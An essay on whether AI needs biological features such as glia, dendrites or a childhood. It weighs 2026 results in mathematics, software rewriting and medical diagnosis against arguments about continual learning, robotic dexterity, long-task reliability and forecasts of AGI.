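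In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its AI, Claude, had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros obey the hypothesis, and Claude's attempt raised this to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might work again. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made tens of suggestions that amazed him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result, to 16 November.

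Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers ran the proof through several independent checkers and confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already written and vetted. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that his checks accepted all 175,187 files and, later, a 76,000-line version.

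The proof is correct, but people don't yet understand it well. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen steps without verifying them.

### Rewriting software and diagnosing disease

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of it to another programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by Engineer's Codex, describes a similar project at GitHub that produced more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of that work, with a team behind him. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

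In a rewrite, the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, so an AI can compare the two and correct its mistakes. People had also already decided what the software was for. These projects are good evidence that AI can carry out a very large job, but weaker evidence that it can choose what to build.

In a Microsoft study that *Science* published in October, an AI system and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. According to the company's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system, MAI-DxO, was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the physicians 36%, although the physicians could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

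The first comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because a generalist would normally send a very hard case to a specialist. The second is fairer, and the gap there is still large. But neither side saw a patient, and both worked from cases that someone else had already written up.

### Which claims these results refute

None of these systems does everything people can do, so they cannot refute the claim that *general* intelligence requires glia or a childhood. They do refute narrower claims. *Why Brains Beat AI*, for example, suggested that a network that can't rewire itself may be incapable of the creative leaps that research needs. Claude doesn't grow new connections as it works, yet it supplied many of the ideas in the most sought-after proof in mathematics. Even if Alpöge made the decisive leap at the start, there were tens of later steps that he had not thought of.

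The new proof does not refute the strict form of Penrose's argument, which concerns truths that a given system of axioms cannot prove, because the proof uses only Lean's axioms. But if computers can do mathematics this difficult within a fixed system, mathematicians' skill does not come from the special kind of insight that Penrose attributes to them.

AI results in mathematics, code and written medical cases do little to test Fjelland's claim that intelligence requires growing up among people and things, because unspoken physical knowledge matters least in those subjects. The models did inherit the results of human development by learning from text written by people who had childhoods, but they did not need a childhood of their own. No achievement could refute Atilgan's claim, because it rests on a definition.

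### Learning after deployment

A language model mostly doesn't get better at a job over months of doing it, as a person does, because its weights stay fixed once training ends. It can use the text it is currently processing (its context), and many products save notes for it to read later. *Continual Learning*, an essay from November 2025, reports that models had made effectively no progress on long-term memory storage, as judged by the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026), a compilation of interviews with AI leaders and other prominent figures from January 2026, still listed learning after deployment as missing. The mathematics and software projects since then did not require a model to keep anything it learned.

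Engineers could let the weights keep changing, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy based on evidence that brains stabilise the synapses behind established skills. When their network learns a new task, it minimises:

error on the new task + Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on it. For example, a single weight might have an old value of 1 and an error on the new task of (w − 3)². If F is 0, the weight moves to 3 and the network forgets the old task. If F is 9, the weight moves only to 1.2, so the network keeps the old skill but learns the new task less well. A large network can do better because different tasks depend on different weights.

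Of AI's present shortfalls, forgetting old tasks while learning new ones comes closest to a missing biological feature. Dendrites may help too. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, Abhiram Iyer and colleagues (2022) added dendrite-like branches to a small network, which then learned up to 100 versions of a digit-recognition task in turn and forgot much less than a standard network. Astrocytes, a type of glia, seem to control how firmly mice keep a fear memory. But Kirkpatrick and Iyer both worked in software, and nobody has shown that a glia-like part solves the problem in a large model.

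Companies also have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. A model that changed every day would need new safety tests every day, and something it learned from one customer might come out in a conversation with another.

### Physical skill

In 1988 Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. The pattern has lasted. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which tested simulated robots on 50 household chores, the winning entry scored 26%, including credit for partly finished chores. That result is a year old and newer systems may well do better, but no robot yet matches the all-round competence of an ordinary person in an unfamiliar kitchen.

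Many roboticists blame a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but almost nobody had recorded the forces and movements involved in washing up. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. A thousand robots working day and night would take a century to collect that many years of experience, while a million would take about five weeks. The shortage could therefore end quickly if companies first sold enough useful robots.

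Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks more data of the usual kind won't be enough to make robots good with their hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he points out that developers train robots largely on video, which leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a person with numbed fingertips takes about four times as long to pick up and light a match. This is a convincing case for one biological feature, the skin's sense of touch. Engineers can build touch sensors, though not yet good ones, and Brooks's argument gives no reason to think a robot needs glia to use them.

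### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures reliability by the length of the software tasks a model can complete. It times human experts on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the record as 1.5 hours in April and 3 hours 6 minutes in May, when METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, Todd thought the record was on track to reach 6 hours by the end of the year (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

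Four successes in five is poor by the standards of many jobs. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed in 2025 that an AI agent has about the same chance of a fatal mistake in each stretch of a task. With the figure from May, the chance of success on a task of t hours would be:

p = 0.8^(t / 3.1)

The success rate for a task that takes a 40-hour working week would be about 6%. For 99% reliability, the task could be no longer than about 8 minutes. Ord noted that people's success rates fall more slowly than AI systems' as tasks get longer, perhaps because people are better at noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

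The Riemann proof was far longer than any of METR's tasks, and it succeeded because Lean caught each error as it occurred. Reliability therefore seems to depend heavily on whether something can check the work. Training also depends on such checks, since developers can automatically reward a model for a proof that compiles or a program that passes its tests. Most office work has no such test. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

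Scarce feedback explains this unevenness better than missing biology does. If models lacked a brain mechanism needed for all long chains of reasoning, they should also fail at long proofs. People may have a mechanism that they use only when nothing checks their work for them, but nobody has identified one.

### Allen and Greaves's forecast

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who had also founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected superhuman machines by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

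1. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware.
2. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain in enough detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, because researchers have only scraped the surface.
4. The other two routes are no more promising.

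They expected the first route to determine how fast the field progressed. *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as saying that Kurzweil's timetable would require much faster progress in understanding "every facet of the human brain". They dismissed building from scratch because AI programs were brittle, and gave the example of a chess program that can't use its skill to play other games.

Allen and Greaves's prediction about timing can't be checked until 2045, but their reasoning has held up poorly. Neuroscientists still dispute whether astrocytes release transmitters in everyday conditions and how a single neuron learns, so the great acceleration in brain science has not happened. AI advanced anyway, through the approach Allen and Greaves considered least promising. A single language model can now write software, discuss an illness and work on a proof.

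Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. He was right that understanding could come later, but he had brain scanning in mind. Engineers instead trained networks on text, and they don't fully understand those networks.

### What forecasters expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

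The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%).

This definition excludes physical work, so clumsy robots would not delay AGI in this sense. The condition on cost matters more to the biological arguments, because even a very intelligent machine would fail it if the machine had to imitate every dendrite and doing so were as expensive as the highest estimates.

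Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress, especially in mathematics. Most of these comparisons come from Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who scored his own forecasts along with other people's. The last comes from Mowshowitz.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |
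| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (the forecasting site Metaculus, November 2026) | 2035 | days later |

Some of the Metaculus forecasts were out of date, as Mowshowitz points out, so the last row exaggerates the error a little. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The errors in the mathematics forecasts suggest that the panel's date for AGI may be too late, but they don't show by how much, because AGI also requires kinds of work in which progress is harder to measure.

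These forecasts almost entirely leave out glia and child development. The institute's published highlights mention neither. Kokotajlo and his colleagues base their forecast on the length of the tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers and how much its developers earn. Cotra's biological anchors are a partial exception, since they include the computation a brain does as it grows and make some allowance for glia.

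Doubts about present methods are much more common than doubts based on biology. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who thinks so could still expect the missing idea to come from computer science rather than biology.

### Researchers who look to the brain

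Some researchers expect advances in AI to come from neuroscience. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Anthony Zador and colleagues (2023) argue that human reasoning depends on the abilities to sense and move that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years. They propose comparing artificial animals with real ones, for example by testing whether a robot beaver can build a dam. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are co-authors.

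The paper's argument fits the slow progress in robotics well but the mathematics badly. If abstract reasoning had to rest on an animal's physical skills, machines should have learned to build dams before they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They may have managed without those skills by learning from people who had them.

Jeff Hawkins, who co-wrote that paper, has a more specific theory. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he proposes that the human cortex contains about 150,000 small columns, each of which learns models of objects by tracking where a sensor is on them. A column that receives input from a fingertip, for example, would learn a cup's shape as the finger moves around it. Hawkins thinks machines will have to learn through movement and keep learning throughout their lives, as people do, and his team is building software on these principles. If that software learned physical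 skills from little experience and retained them, neuroscience would have supplied something AI lacked, and the software would still run on ordinary chips.
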